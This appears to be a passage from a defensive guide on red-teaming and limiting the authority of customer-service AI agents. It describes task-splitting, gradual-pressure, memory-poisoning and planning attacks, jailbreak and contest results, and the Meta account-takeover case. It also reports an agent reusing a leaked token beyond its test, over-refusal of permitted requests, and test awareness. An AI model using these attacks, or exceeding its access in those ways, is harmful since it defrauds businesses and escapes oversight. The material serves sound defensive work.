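*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested whether agents would carry out harmful tasks that had been split into steps. It used 253 tasks, such as stealing data, altering invoices and tampering with audit records. A language model split each task into about six steps on average. Three safety classifiers, given each step on its own, rated about 97% of the steps harmless. The researchers gave the tasks to seven agents, which ran on models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Six of the agents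 refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole. When given the tasks in steps, the same six refused a step in only 5.5% to 16.6% of tasks, and they completed far more tasks than before. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused few tasks in either form.

The researchers cleared the conversation after every step to imitate an attacker who uses a new account each time. The agents therefore never saw the whole aim, except through traces that earlier steps had left in files and databases. An agent that refused every harmless-looking step would be useless, so the low refusal rates aren't evidence of poor judgment. The experiment doesn't show how the agents would behave if they could remember the earlier steps. Even if an operator stores a complete history for each account, it won't link several accounts belonging to one person or include steps the attacker carried out with another company's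 model.

Splitting the task lets an attacker keep using a capable agent. Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the tasks, without splitting them, to a small model that had lost its safety training. It didn't refuse any of the tasks, but it completed none.

With gradual pressure, by contrast, the attacker stays in one conversation and asks for slightly more each time. A customer might ask about the refund policy, get the agent to agree that the policy is unfair in her case, then ask for a small exception and later a larger one. The agent can usually see the earlier messages, so it has more evidence than an agent that sees only one step. But it needs to compare each request with a fixed standard, such as the original rule and the total it has already refunded to this customer. If it compares the latest request only with the previous one, every step looks small. In a long conversation, the program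 may also shorten or drop old messages to save space, which could remove the original rule or the first concession from the agent's view.

There is less evidence about how well gradual attacks work against agents. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) observes that safety tests for agents typically give a single malicious instruction and let the agent carry it out, so they don't measure what happens when an attacker adapts over several messages. It converts the AgentHarm tasks into longer conversations to test this. Cartagena and Teixeira's study doesn't measure it either, because each run has only one user message. Researchers developed many of the gradual attacks in Mia and colleagues' catalogue against chat models. Models with tools refuse less often, which suggests that agents could be more vulnerable, but this is an inference. An agent that looks up the refund record before each payment might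 resist better than a chatbot.

### Planted memories

An attacker can plant a false entry in an agent's long-term memory without access to the memory store. In MINJA, an attack from Mia and colleagues' catalogue, the attacker sends only ordinary messages, which lead the agent to save a harmful entry itself. The entry does nothing until a later request causes the agent to retrieve it.

At that point the agent would need a record of who caused the entry, when, and whether anyone had checked it, but many memory systems return only the entry's text. An entry that reads "refunds over €200 no longer need a receipt" looks the same whether it came from the shop's staff or from a customer three weeks ago. The attacker may no longer be active, and the customer who gets the improper refund may have done nothing wrong. An investigator who reads only that customer's conversation would find no attack.

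The attack depends on the agent retrieving the planted entry at the right time, but retrieval doesn't always change what the agent does. When Mia and colleagues tested MINJA, the agent always retrieved the planted entries, yet harmful final replies rose only from 13.5% to 17.3%. Those percentages fit a test of 52 requests, in which case the increase was two replies.

### How one unsafe step spreads

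Mia and colleagues sort attacks that need no access to a model's internals by the part of the agent they target: its exchange with the user, its planning and reasoning, its tools, its memory, or its messages to other agents. These parts pass information to one another, so a false claim that enters through one can reach the others.

Suppose a customer tells the shop's agent that a manager has approved refunds for all her recent orders. The agent plans the refunds and calls the refund tool for each order. The payment system's confirmations then appear in the conversation and seem to show that the refunds were proper, although they confirm only that the payments went through. The agent saves a note that this customer has standing approval. In her next conversation, it retrieves the note and doesn't ask about approval. If it briefs a second agent that handles store credit, that agent receives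 the claim from another of the shop's agents instead of from the customer. Each step makes the claim look more official without adding any evidence for it.

A tester who reads only an agent's final replies might miss an attack that makes its plans unsafe. Mia and colleagues tested TRACE, an attack on the agent's planning, against an agent whose replies came from the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Without the attack, another model acting as judge rated 26% of the agent's plans unsafe and 13.5% of its final replies harmful. With the attack, unsafe plans rose to 91.5%, while harmful replies fell slightly, to 11.5%. One defence reduced harmful replies to zero but left 94% of the plans unsafe.

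These results are good evidence that a safe reply can hide an unsafe plan, but weaker evidence that an unsafe plan leads to unsafe tool use. The judge rated 75% of the agent's tool interactions unsafe without the attack and 68% with it. The agent was already using its tools unsafely, so the experiment had little chance of showing that an unsafe plan made its tool use worse. A stronger model might have used its tools more safely without the attack, making the attack's effect clearer, or it might have dropped the unsafe plan before acting on it.

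The order of events also helps hide the damage. The model writes its final reply after the program has run the tool calls, and often after the agent has saved its notes. A filter that replaces a harmful reply with a refusal cannot reverse a refund the agent has already issued, and it may remove the only sign of trouble a person reading the conversation would have noticed.

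## Testing how often the agent gives way

An agent can refuse a refund in words and still pay it, so a test has to check where the money went. The test should give the operator an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the forbidden result. Published failure rates for agents range from below 1% to more than 60%, depending on the model, the attacker and what the testers count as a failure. Every agent has its own tools and rules, so operators can reuse the researchers' methods but have to measure the rate for their own agent.

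### Setting up the test

The operator builds the list of forbidden outcomes from the inventory. For each tool, the list gives the results that would break a rule, in terms a program can check. For example, a program can look for a refund on an order that the courier has recorded as delivered, or a new email address on one customer's account when the request came from another customer. "Someone tricks the agent into a refund" is too vague to check. The refund tool doesn't go on the list, because most refunds are legitimate.

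Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, used a method that can catch violations the person writing the list might not think of. They told an agent to ignore an imaginary airline's policy and ran it on 50 customer-service tasks. They then compared its tool calls with the correct ones and examined the differences by hand. In 20 tasks, the customer's request led to a real violation, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. A shop could do the same with old support conversations.

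The test copy should have the live agent's model, system prompt, program and tools, but invented customers and a payment system that moves no money. Testing the model alone isn't enough, because the program around it also affects how often attacks succeed. *Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) put the same model into eight common agent designs and attacked each through channels such as user messages, documents and memory. The average rate of security failures ranged from 29% to 51%, depending on the design. The tasks were research questions, so the exact rates may not carry over to a shop.

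The copy must also hold no live credentials and have no route to real systems. OpenAI describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a simulated network to break into, along with open internet access. The model reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view and registered accounts with outside companies. Nobody had told it explicitly how it was allowed to use the internet, which UK AISI considers a possible cause.

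Testers should attack the copy as a customer would, with an ordinary account and a chat window. Another language model can play the customer, which makes it practical to run hundreds of conversations. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to do this against a retail agent with 33 tools and a written policy. Each simulated customer had a story, a personality and a set of persuasion tactics, and changed its approach according to the agent's replies. The simulated customers never saw the policy or the tools. The researchers discarded runs in which the model refused to play a dishonest customer. Counting those runs as failed attacks would make the agent look safer than it is.

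Some testers should read the policy first, because attackers can usually find a shop's refund rules on its website. When Nakash and colleagues gave a simulated attacker the airline's policy and had it plan around the rules, the attacker got GPT-4o to break a rule in 70% of attempts. An attacker that simply asked for what it wanted succeeded in 42.5%, and a well-known general-purpose jailbreak in only 35%. A shop that tests its agent only with jailbreaks from the internet may miss the attacks most likely to work.

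After each conversation, a program compares the database with the state that the permitted actions would have left. Hashemi Rad and colleagues required an exact match except in free-text fields, such as the reason on a support ticket, where another model judged whether two wordings meant the same thing. The program also has to check the log of tool calls to detect an agent that reads someone else's order, because reading changes nothing in the database.

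### Running harmless tasks beside the attacks

An agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score against attacks, so a test needs to pair each attack with a similar request that the policy allows. In one *TACT-Bench* attack, a customer asks for a refund to a new gift card, with the card sent to an outside email address without the required approval. In the paired harmless request, a customer asks for the refund to a gift card already linked to the account.

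Hashemi Rad and colleagues combine the two results in a single score. An agent earns credit for refusing an attack only in proportion to its success on the matching harmless tasks, so one that refuses every attack but completes half of those tasks scores 50%. A single score makes models easy to compare, but an operator should look at both numbers, because a stolen refund and a lost sale cost different amounts.

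Current models also over-refuse. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests of its coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

Harmless twins also help identify agents that seem safe only because they don't finish their tasks. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. GPT-6.1 Sol, at a high reasoning setting, carried out the harmful action in only 0.2% of runs. But in 93% of the runs it looped until it reached the step limit, so the low rate was no evidence that it would refuse. Claude Opus 5 stopped on 23.8% to 32.5% of the harmless tasks.

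### Customers who push against company policy

The *TACT-Bench* results are the closest published match to the shop's situation. The table gives the share of attacks in which each agent failed. In the first column, the simulated customer had a goal but no set tactics. In the second, it had a tailored story and tactics. In the third, it made an unrelated honest request before attacking in the same conversation.

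| Model | No set tactics | Tailored story and tactics | Tailored attack after an honest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 47% | 64% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% | 48% | 64% |

These failure rates include more than successful fraud. Once a simulated customer ran out of tactics, it asked for something the policy allowed, if there was such an option. An agent that resisted the whole attack but didn't complete this last request also counted as a failure. In a real shop, giving in to the attack loses money, while failing to complete a permitted request annoys a customer, so an operator should count the two separately.

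The honest request raised the agents' failure rate by 17 percentage points on average. The longer conversation doesn't seem to explain this, because attacks of similar length without the honest request succeeded less often against GPT-5.6 Sol and Mistral Large 3. Sending the whole policy again just before the attack didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash either. Hashemi Rad and colleagues think the first request builds trust. Whatever the cause, a test that starts every conversation with the attack will probably underestimate the risk.

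How often an agent gives way also depends on the kind of rule. Nakash and colleagues also tested a retail agent that had to verify the customer's identity before taking any sensitive action, and had a tool for doing so. The planning attacker succeeded against GPT-4o in 70% of attempts at the airline but only 2.5% at the retailer. This may be because many of the airline's exceptions depend on facts the customer supplies, such as the reason for cancelling, while the identity rule requires a fixed step whatever the customer says. The weakest of the five models still skipped that step in 31.7% of attempts.

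### Tests with openly malicious tasks

An older kind of test checks whether an agent will help with a plainly criminal task. This matters most to operators whose agents have general tools, such as a web browser or a command line, because a user could turn those tools against outsiders. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 such tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. In one task, the user tells the agent to find a passport forger and email an order. Variations in wording and level of detail bring the total to 440.

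Each task requires two to eight simulated tools, which affect nothing outside the test. A task's harm score is the share of its criteria that the agent meets. Ordinary code checks most of these criteria, such as whether the agent used the tools in the right order, and a language model answers only narrow questions, such as whether a phishing email is plausible. A separate judge looks for refusals in all of the agent's messages, since an agent may refuse after using several tools. The researchers also wrote a harmless version of every task and kept 30% of the tasks private so that providers couldn't train on them.

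The first results showed that a single jailbreak, which the researchers had adapted from one for chatbots, worked on most of the agents:

| Model (2024) | Refused, plain request | Refused, with jailbreak | Harm score, plain request | Harm score, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 16.7% | 13.5% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 3.5% | 15.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 13.6% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
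| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 80.5% |

On the tasks it didn't refuse, the jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, almost exactly its score on the harmless versions. A jailbreak can leave a model unable to do anything useful, but this one barely affected the model's performance on those tasks.

Newer models still differ widely in how often they refuse harmful tasks. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, without a jailbreak, they refused between 35.2% and 94.3% of harmful tasks, and that most refused almost no harmless ones. In *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 84.1% of harmful tasks and GPT-OSS-120B refused 95.5%.

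On *TACT-Bench*, GPT-OSS-120B failed 47% of the tailored attacks. The two tests score failure differently, but the gap from its *AgentHarm* result is still large. A shop can therefore learn little from *AgentHarm* results about how its agent will handle refunds.

### What providers and governments report

Providers publish their own test results in system cards (reports on how they tested a model) and related articles. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the improvement holds over longer sequences of actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as its other recent models.

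*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, highlights a finding more relevant to a shop. In Anthropic's automated tests of behaviour, Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak in that it accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify and cooperated with misuse.

UK AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that gets round a model's safety rules in general. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers still found a way past the protections of every system. The time is a useful measure because it relates to the effort an attacker needs, although a few hours of expert work is little effort if the jailbreak then works for everyone who copies it.

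### Public contests

A contest can bring in far more attackers than an operator could hire. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran one with $171,800 in prizes and sponsorship from UK AISI and several leading labs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 of these produced a policy violation. Automated judges scored the attempts first, and human experts from the British and American government institutes handled appeals.

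Attacks through the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, and instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time. An operator who tests only the chat window may therefore miss the more effective kind of attack. Participants found at least one successful attack on every model in every scenario where they tested it.

The organisers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With 10 to 100 attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in nearly all scenarios. The organisers had selected these attacks because they worked, so an attacker starting from nothing would need more attempts.

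*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that covered only hidden instructions. Attackers also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing what had happened. Of 271,588 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%, but attackers still succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Contestants could see the whole earlier conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger, so a real attacker would usually have a harder time. But contestants had only one message in which to succeed.

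The contest has become a regular event, with rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week public bounty for hidden-instruction attacks on agents as companies deploy them, which should reflect an operator's real risk more closely than attacks on simulated tools do.

### What a small success rate means

If the shop's testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1%. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%. The testers can rule out only rates higher than that with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this upper limit, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

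A low rate is less comforting when an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. In the airline test, a 70% success rate per attempt predicted a 99% chance of at least one success in four attempts, but the actual figure was 85%. The agent resisted all four attempts on three of the 20 tasks and gave way in most attempts on the other 17. When some targets are much harder than others, repeated attempts on the same target add less than the formula predicts. But an attacker can choose the target, and will move on from a hard one.

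Attackers also learn from their failures, and a successful attack often works again. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated the successful attacks on the same models, those on the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time. A fraudster may need 100 attempts to get the first €500 refund and only about two more to get the second. The formula gives the chance of a first success, not the total loss, which depends on how quickly the shop notices.

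The same problem can make the test smaller than it looks. Each *TACT-Bench* set without the honest first request has 153 attacks, but these are nine versions each of 17 scenarios, with different details such as names and order numbers. If an agent resisted all 153 and the results were independent, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 2%. If all nine versions of a scenario always had the same outcome, there would be only 17 independent results, and the limit would be about 16%. A shop with a fixed budget would probably learn more from 50 different stories than from the same story run 300 times.

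### How a test can mislead

Any fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist as providers learn about it. Dziemian and colleagues gave each lab the attacks on its own models, which helps the labs fix them but makes those attacks less useful for later tests. They also cite earlier research in which attackers adapted to defences with a reported attack success rate of 0% and got past them. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a success rate of 0.1% for single attempts using attacks from the earlier contest's collection, against about 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview clearly does better against that collection, but new attacks might succeed more often.

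Attacks borrowed from weaker models can be even more misleading. None of the contest attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. An operator should develop attacks against the model it plans to use or borrow them from a stronger one.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. These signs don't prove that the model changed its behaviour, but they make a good result less convincing. An operator can make the test harder to recognise by giving the copy realistic names, prices and order histories, and by removing clues such as a customer called "Test User".

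Judges that read only text miss much of what an agent does. *Regret Dominates Surprise* detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". This method would count an agent as refusing even if it wrote such a phrase after making the harmful call. The reason for a refusal also matters. Rodríguez and colleagues separate refusals in which the agent objects to the harm from those in which it only mentions a missing tool. The second kind may disappear once the operator connects the tool.

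Model judges can be accurate if researchers check them. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a judge agreed with human experts on 97.6% of 250 cases. Nawal and colleagues worried that their main judge, GPT-4o, might be lenient towards another OpenAI model, so they had a Claude model judge the same answers and found no sign of leniency.

Tools in a test are often simpler than the real ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues say that their imitation tools make the tasks easier and less realistic, so a high harm score doesn't prove that an agent could commit the crime with real tools. For an operator, the greater danger is that the test misses attacks that would work on the real agent. If the test copy leaves out the mail tool, for example, testers won't find attacks that combine it with the order records.

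### What to ask for before accepting a claim of robustness

A supplier may say that its agent resisted 99% of attacks. A reviewer should ask to see:

- **The forbidden outcomes**, with the success rate for each. An average can hide one outcome that attackers achieve easily, and that one may be the most expensive.
- **What counts as an attempt.** In the contest that covered only hidden instructions, participants made 271,588 attempts but sent only 67,634 for judging. The success rate is 3.2% of the first number and 12.8% of the second.
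- **How many different scenarios and attackers the test included**, how long the attackers had, whether they could adapt, and which runs the testers excluded.
- **Results on harmless tasks**, from the same version of the agent with the same settings.
- **Full logs of some runs**, including ones that the testers scored as safe. The logs should show the tool calls and the state of the database afterwards.
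- **The exact version tested**, including the model, system prompt, tools and permissions. If the supplier has since added a refund tool, the old result doesn't cover it.

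## Limiting the agent's authority to that of the person it serves

A low attack success rate doesn't protect a shop for long if attackers can keep trying, so the operator also has to limit what the agent can do when an attack succeeds. The basic limit is to give the agent no more authority than the person it is serving. Meta's support assistant lacked that limit in 2026, and attackers used it to take over thousands of Instagram accounts.

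### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts, and that the assistant could reset passwords and do other account maintenance, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Attackers could name someone else's account, give the assistant their own email address, and get the means to set a new password. They needed no role-play or gradual pressure. The accounts they took over included those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force.

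Meta reported 20,225 affected people to the authorities in Maine. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give 17 April as the date of the breach and 31 May as the date Meta discovered it, or roughly 450 accounts a day. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted accounts that had no two-factor login, whose password someone had reset through the tool, and which hackers had probably entered. The true number may be lower, because the real owner may have reset the password in some of those cases.

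The attack failed on accounts with two-factor login, because a new password alone doesn't open them and the assistant had no power to waive the second factor.

Meta switched the tool off, cancelled the reset links, reset affected users' passwords and made those users pass a security check. It also removed the code that let the chatbot reset accounts and began checking its other chatbots, according to *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security).

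### Whether it was a jailbreak

Meta says in its notice that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and blames a bug in separate code that failed to check that the address matched the one on the account. If so, nobody had to make the model break a rule. Under Mia and colleagues' definition, the attack would be a jailbreak only if it bypassed an explicit policy, such as an instruction never to send reset links to a new address. The passages SecurityWeek quotes from the notice mention no such instruction.

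The Meta case fits Hardy's confused deputy better. The attacker sent a request to Meta's assistant, which had the authority to reset passwords, and the system behind the assistant never checked whether that authority should be used for the attacker's request.

Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, concludes more broadly that chatbots aren't trustworthy enough for this job. He writes that Meta has probably blocked this particular tactic, but that there are many others nobody can block as a class. His conclusion seems right when the assistant itself judges who owns an account. It is less convincing when the reset system sends links only to addresses already on file, because the attacker's wording then can't change where the link goes. A commenter on Schneier's post suggested this restriction and added that the assistant should have no direct access to the reset codes.

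But the address check would also shut out some of the locked-out users Meta built the tool for, because they will have lost their old email address too. They need another proof of identity that the model cannot waive, such as a backup code or an identity document examined by a member of staff. Account recovery is therefore one of the worst jobs to give an agent, since honest users want exceptions before the program has verified who they are.

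### Taking identity from the login

The user's identity must come from a login that the model cannot alter, and the system behind each tool must itself check that user's rights.

In the shop, the customer logs in and the shop's program keeps her customer number outside the conversation. When the model asks to look up an order, the program attaches a credential that works only for that customer. The order system compares her number with the one on the order and returns nothing if they differ. If she convinces the model that she is the shop's manager, her number stays the same because the model doesn't set it. A visitor who hasn't logged in should get only what the shop would publish on its website.

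The order system has to make this check itself. If it accepts any request from the shop's general database account, anyone who finds another way in, such as a tool server with no login, can avoid the check. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes a similar fault in MCP servers. A user authorises the server once, and the server then uses that authorisation to accept calls from an attacker's agent. A server that checks the caller on every call rejects the attacker's calls.

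Popular toolkits for building agents leave this work to the operator. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company. All of them let the operator choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a particular call, with its amount and recipient, is allowed.

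To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic used a mock payment system and a fixed tool call that stood in for the output of a persuaded model. The call changed the account that receives a merchant's earnings, and LangChain ran it. Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the new account wasn't on the operator's list. ScopeGate also limits the size of each payment and rejects any call that no rule covers. The operator has to write these rules without using the model's output, because an attacker who can influence the call could otherwise influence the rules too.

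ScopeGate blocked all 48 evasions in a prepared set, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could read the reasons for earlier rejections. These were small tests by the person who built the control, but they exposed a bug in an early version. The program rejected any payment greater than the maximum, but the special value "not a number" is never greater than anything, so a payment with that value passed. The corrected version accepts only a finite amount between zero and the maximum.

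The check matters more for operators who choose cheap models, as many do for customer service. Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models with hidden instructions that presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. Models priced for high-volume work attempted the action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for flagship models.

Telling the model who the user is and what they may do, and letting it decide, would be easier. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models and 135 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair differed only in one fact that the program controls, such as the user's permissions, so the agent should have carried out one and refused the other. Without this fact, the models carried out both requests in 55% of pairs and handled both correctly in 5.8%. When given the user's permissions and a label showing who wrote each document, they handled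 both correctly in 49%.

Siu and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a perfect outside check blocked every forbidden call. The score rose only to 63%, because the models still failed to complete 37% of the permitted requests. The most common reason in their responses was that the material was sensitive. An outside check can block forbidden actions, but an operator also needs a model that carries out permitted requests.

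A check that admits only the owner is simple to program, but it can be too strict, because people often have good reason to use things they don't own. *BACGUARD* (2026) gives the example of a task in Kanboard, a project management program, that an administrator creates and shares with one colleague. An owner-only rule locks the colleague out. In the shop, it could also block someone who wants to return a gift, or an employee who asks about an order that a co-worker placed. BACGUARD reads the application's records of who shares what, and leaves the decision to the application or a reviewer when those records are unclear.

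### Narrowing what remains

Once the agent is limited to the user's rights, the operator can restrict it further. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several things to limit: which tools the model can see, at which steps it may use them, what values each call may contain, how much data comes back, and what authority a second agent inherits.

Removing a tool is the easiest and most reliable way to limit an agent's authority, because an attacker can't persuade the agent to use a tool it doesn't have. The operator loses whatever the tool did, but that may not matter if the agent used it only twice a month.

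Read-only access prevents payments and deletions, but it doesn't protect privacy. Once a customer has read every order, the shop can't undo the harm. Read-only access also tends not to last, because later tasks need more access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an attack on a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store their code. A credential that could only read one project would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve a different project.

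A credential that expires within minutes is of little use to someone who steals it from a log file the next day. Short expiry protects much less against a jailbreak, because the attacker is talking to the agent while the credential is still valid. Long tasks need a way to renew the credential, and the operator has to decide what to check before renewing it.

A spending cap limits the loss directly, but only if it applies to total spending over time. In one test case in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an agent makes ten payments of $50 towards a goal of $500. A cap of $50 per payment allows all ten.

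Isolated execution means running the agent where it cannot reach other programs, files or credentials. It suits agents that run commands, because a jailbroken agent can then damage only its own workspace. The drawbacks grow when a task needs several applications to share data. IsolateGPT is a research system that keeps applications apart and asks the user to confirm risky exchanges between them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, on tasks that needed several tools, IsolateGPT completed up to 34% fewer than an unprotected agent and raised false alarms in up to 20%. The paper also presents a competing system, SEAgent, and reports that it matched the unprotected agent.

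Isolation also doesn't protect anything the operator deliberately connects to the agent. An agent on its own virtual machine can still empty a mailbox if it has the password.

### The shop agent with less authority

The shop can apply these limits to its own agent, keeping most of what customers use and removing most of what a fraudster wants:

| Tool | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Any customer's orders | The logged-in customer's own orders |
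| Refund an order | Any order, up to €500 a call, 60 calls an hour | The customer's own orders, to the card that paid, up to €50 per account a month without staff approval |
| Change an email address | Any account | Removed. Customers use the account page, which asks for the password and notifies the old address |
| Send mail | Any address, any text | The customer's saved address, using fixed templates |

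An attacker with 20 accounts can now take at most 20 × €50 = €1,000 a month without staff approval. Under the old limits, the loss could reach €720,000 in a day. The attacker's profit is lower than the €1,000 suggests, because each account needs a real order and the refund goes back to the card that paid for it, so the attacker gets at most €1,000 worth of free goods. A thief with a customer's stolen password can read that customer's orders but gains nothing from a refund to the customer's card.

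The figure holds only if the payment system counts refunds per account, not per conversation, and reserves each amount before paying it. Otherwise an attacker could open ten chats at once and get the full €50 from each. If the shop counts by calendar month, an attacker can take €1,000 on 31 March and another €1,000 on 1 April, so a rolling period of 30 days is better.

The most an attacker can take also grows with the number of accounts. A gang with 1,000 accounts could take €50,000 a month, although it would first have to buy at least that much from the shop. The shop can restrict automatic refunds to accounts with some history, or cap the total across all accounts. If an attacker uses up a shared cap early in the month, honest customers have to wait for staff to handle their refunds.

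The new rules inconvenience those customers most. Someone whose €200 parcel has disappeared used to get the money back in the chat and now waits for an employee. The shop can estimate how often this will happen by checking what share of last year's refunds would have exceeded the cap. It may find that a cap of €80 would spare its staff a lot of work, but 20 accounts could then take €1,600.

Within the cap, the model's judgment still determines whether a claim is paid. A customer who lies convincingly about a broken cup will get €20. The shop can absorb that loss, and might even decide to pay small claims without much argument.

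### Privileges for each task

Fixed limits suit the shop because its agent does only a few things. An office assistant may summarise email and later pay an invoice, so a fixed set of permissions that covers both tasks allows more than either one needs. Several research systems therefore set the agent's permissions separately for each task.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) has a language model read the user's request and write rules for the agent's tool calls. If the user asks for a summary of her recent mail to be sent to her on Slack, the rules allow the agent to read mail and to send Slack messages only to her. Ordinary code blocks any tool call that no rule allows. As the agent learns more about the task, the model may propose new rules. A solver, a program for logical problems, then checks whether they would permit anything that the old ones did not. Narrower rules take effect immediately,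 and wider ones need approval. Only 6% of the changes in the tests widened the rules.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading material that contains hidden instructions meant to divert them. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers automatically approved every wider rule to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules, the rate fell to zero. The researchers report that the agent stayed about as useful as before.

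*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses Hardy's remedy, the capability. Before each tool call, a program outside the model decides whether to issue a signed token for that action. In the paper's banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds, covers one payment, and is issued only to an agent that has a valid token for checking the balance. The recipient must also appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request. If the recipient appears only in a document the agent has read, the program does not issue the token. The checks take less than 0.2 milliseconds.

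On AgentDojo, this reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to zero, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 7.2 percentage points. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 5.1%, and task completion fell by 3.1 points. Some of the attacks that still succeeded used values that the rules didn't cover. The researchers wrote the rules by hand after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, so an agent might lose more usefulness if its operator can't see customers' requests in advance. They also ran each condition only once.

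Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also tested Progent, and their results conflict with the Progent paper's claim about usefulness. In their test, the agent with Progent completed 68% of ordinary tasks, about 13 percentage points less than the unprotected agent. They explain that a model wrote the rules and often allowed only the values it had expected, which blocked legitimate calls with other values. They are promoting a competing system, but their explanation is plausible. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, compared a third system with Progent using hand-written rules and found the two about equally useful. So the loss of usefulness may come from the model-written rules rather than from how Progent enforces them.

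Muruaga's main experiment assumes that the attack on the model has already succeeded. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test program inserts the attacker's call, so the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists. Data theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the protection, depending on the category, and in none with it. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive actions and from 90.5% to 12.1% for tampering, such as adding a false calendar entry.

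| System and model | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Fewer tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o (Shi and colleagues) | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change in its authors' test, about 13 points in a competitor's |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao) | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao) | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
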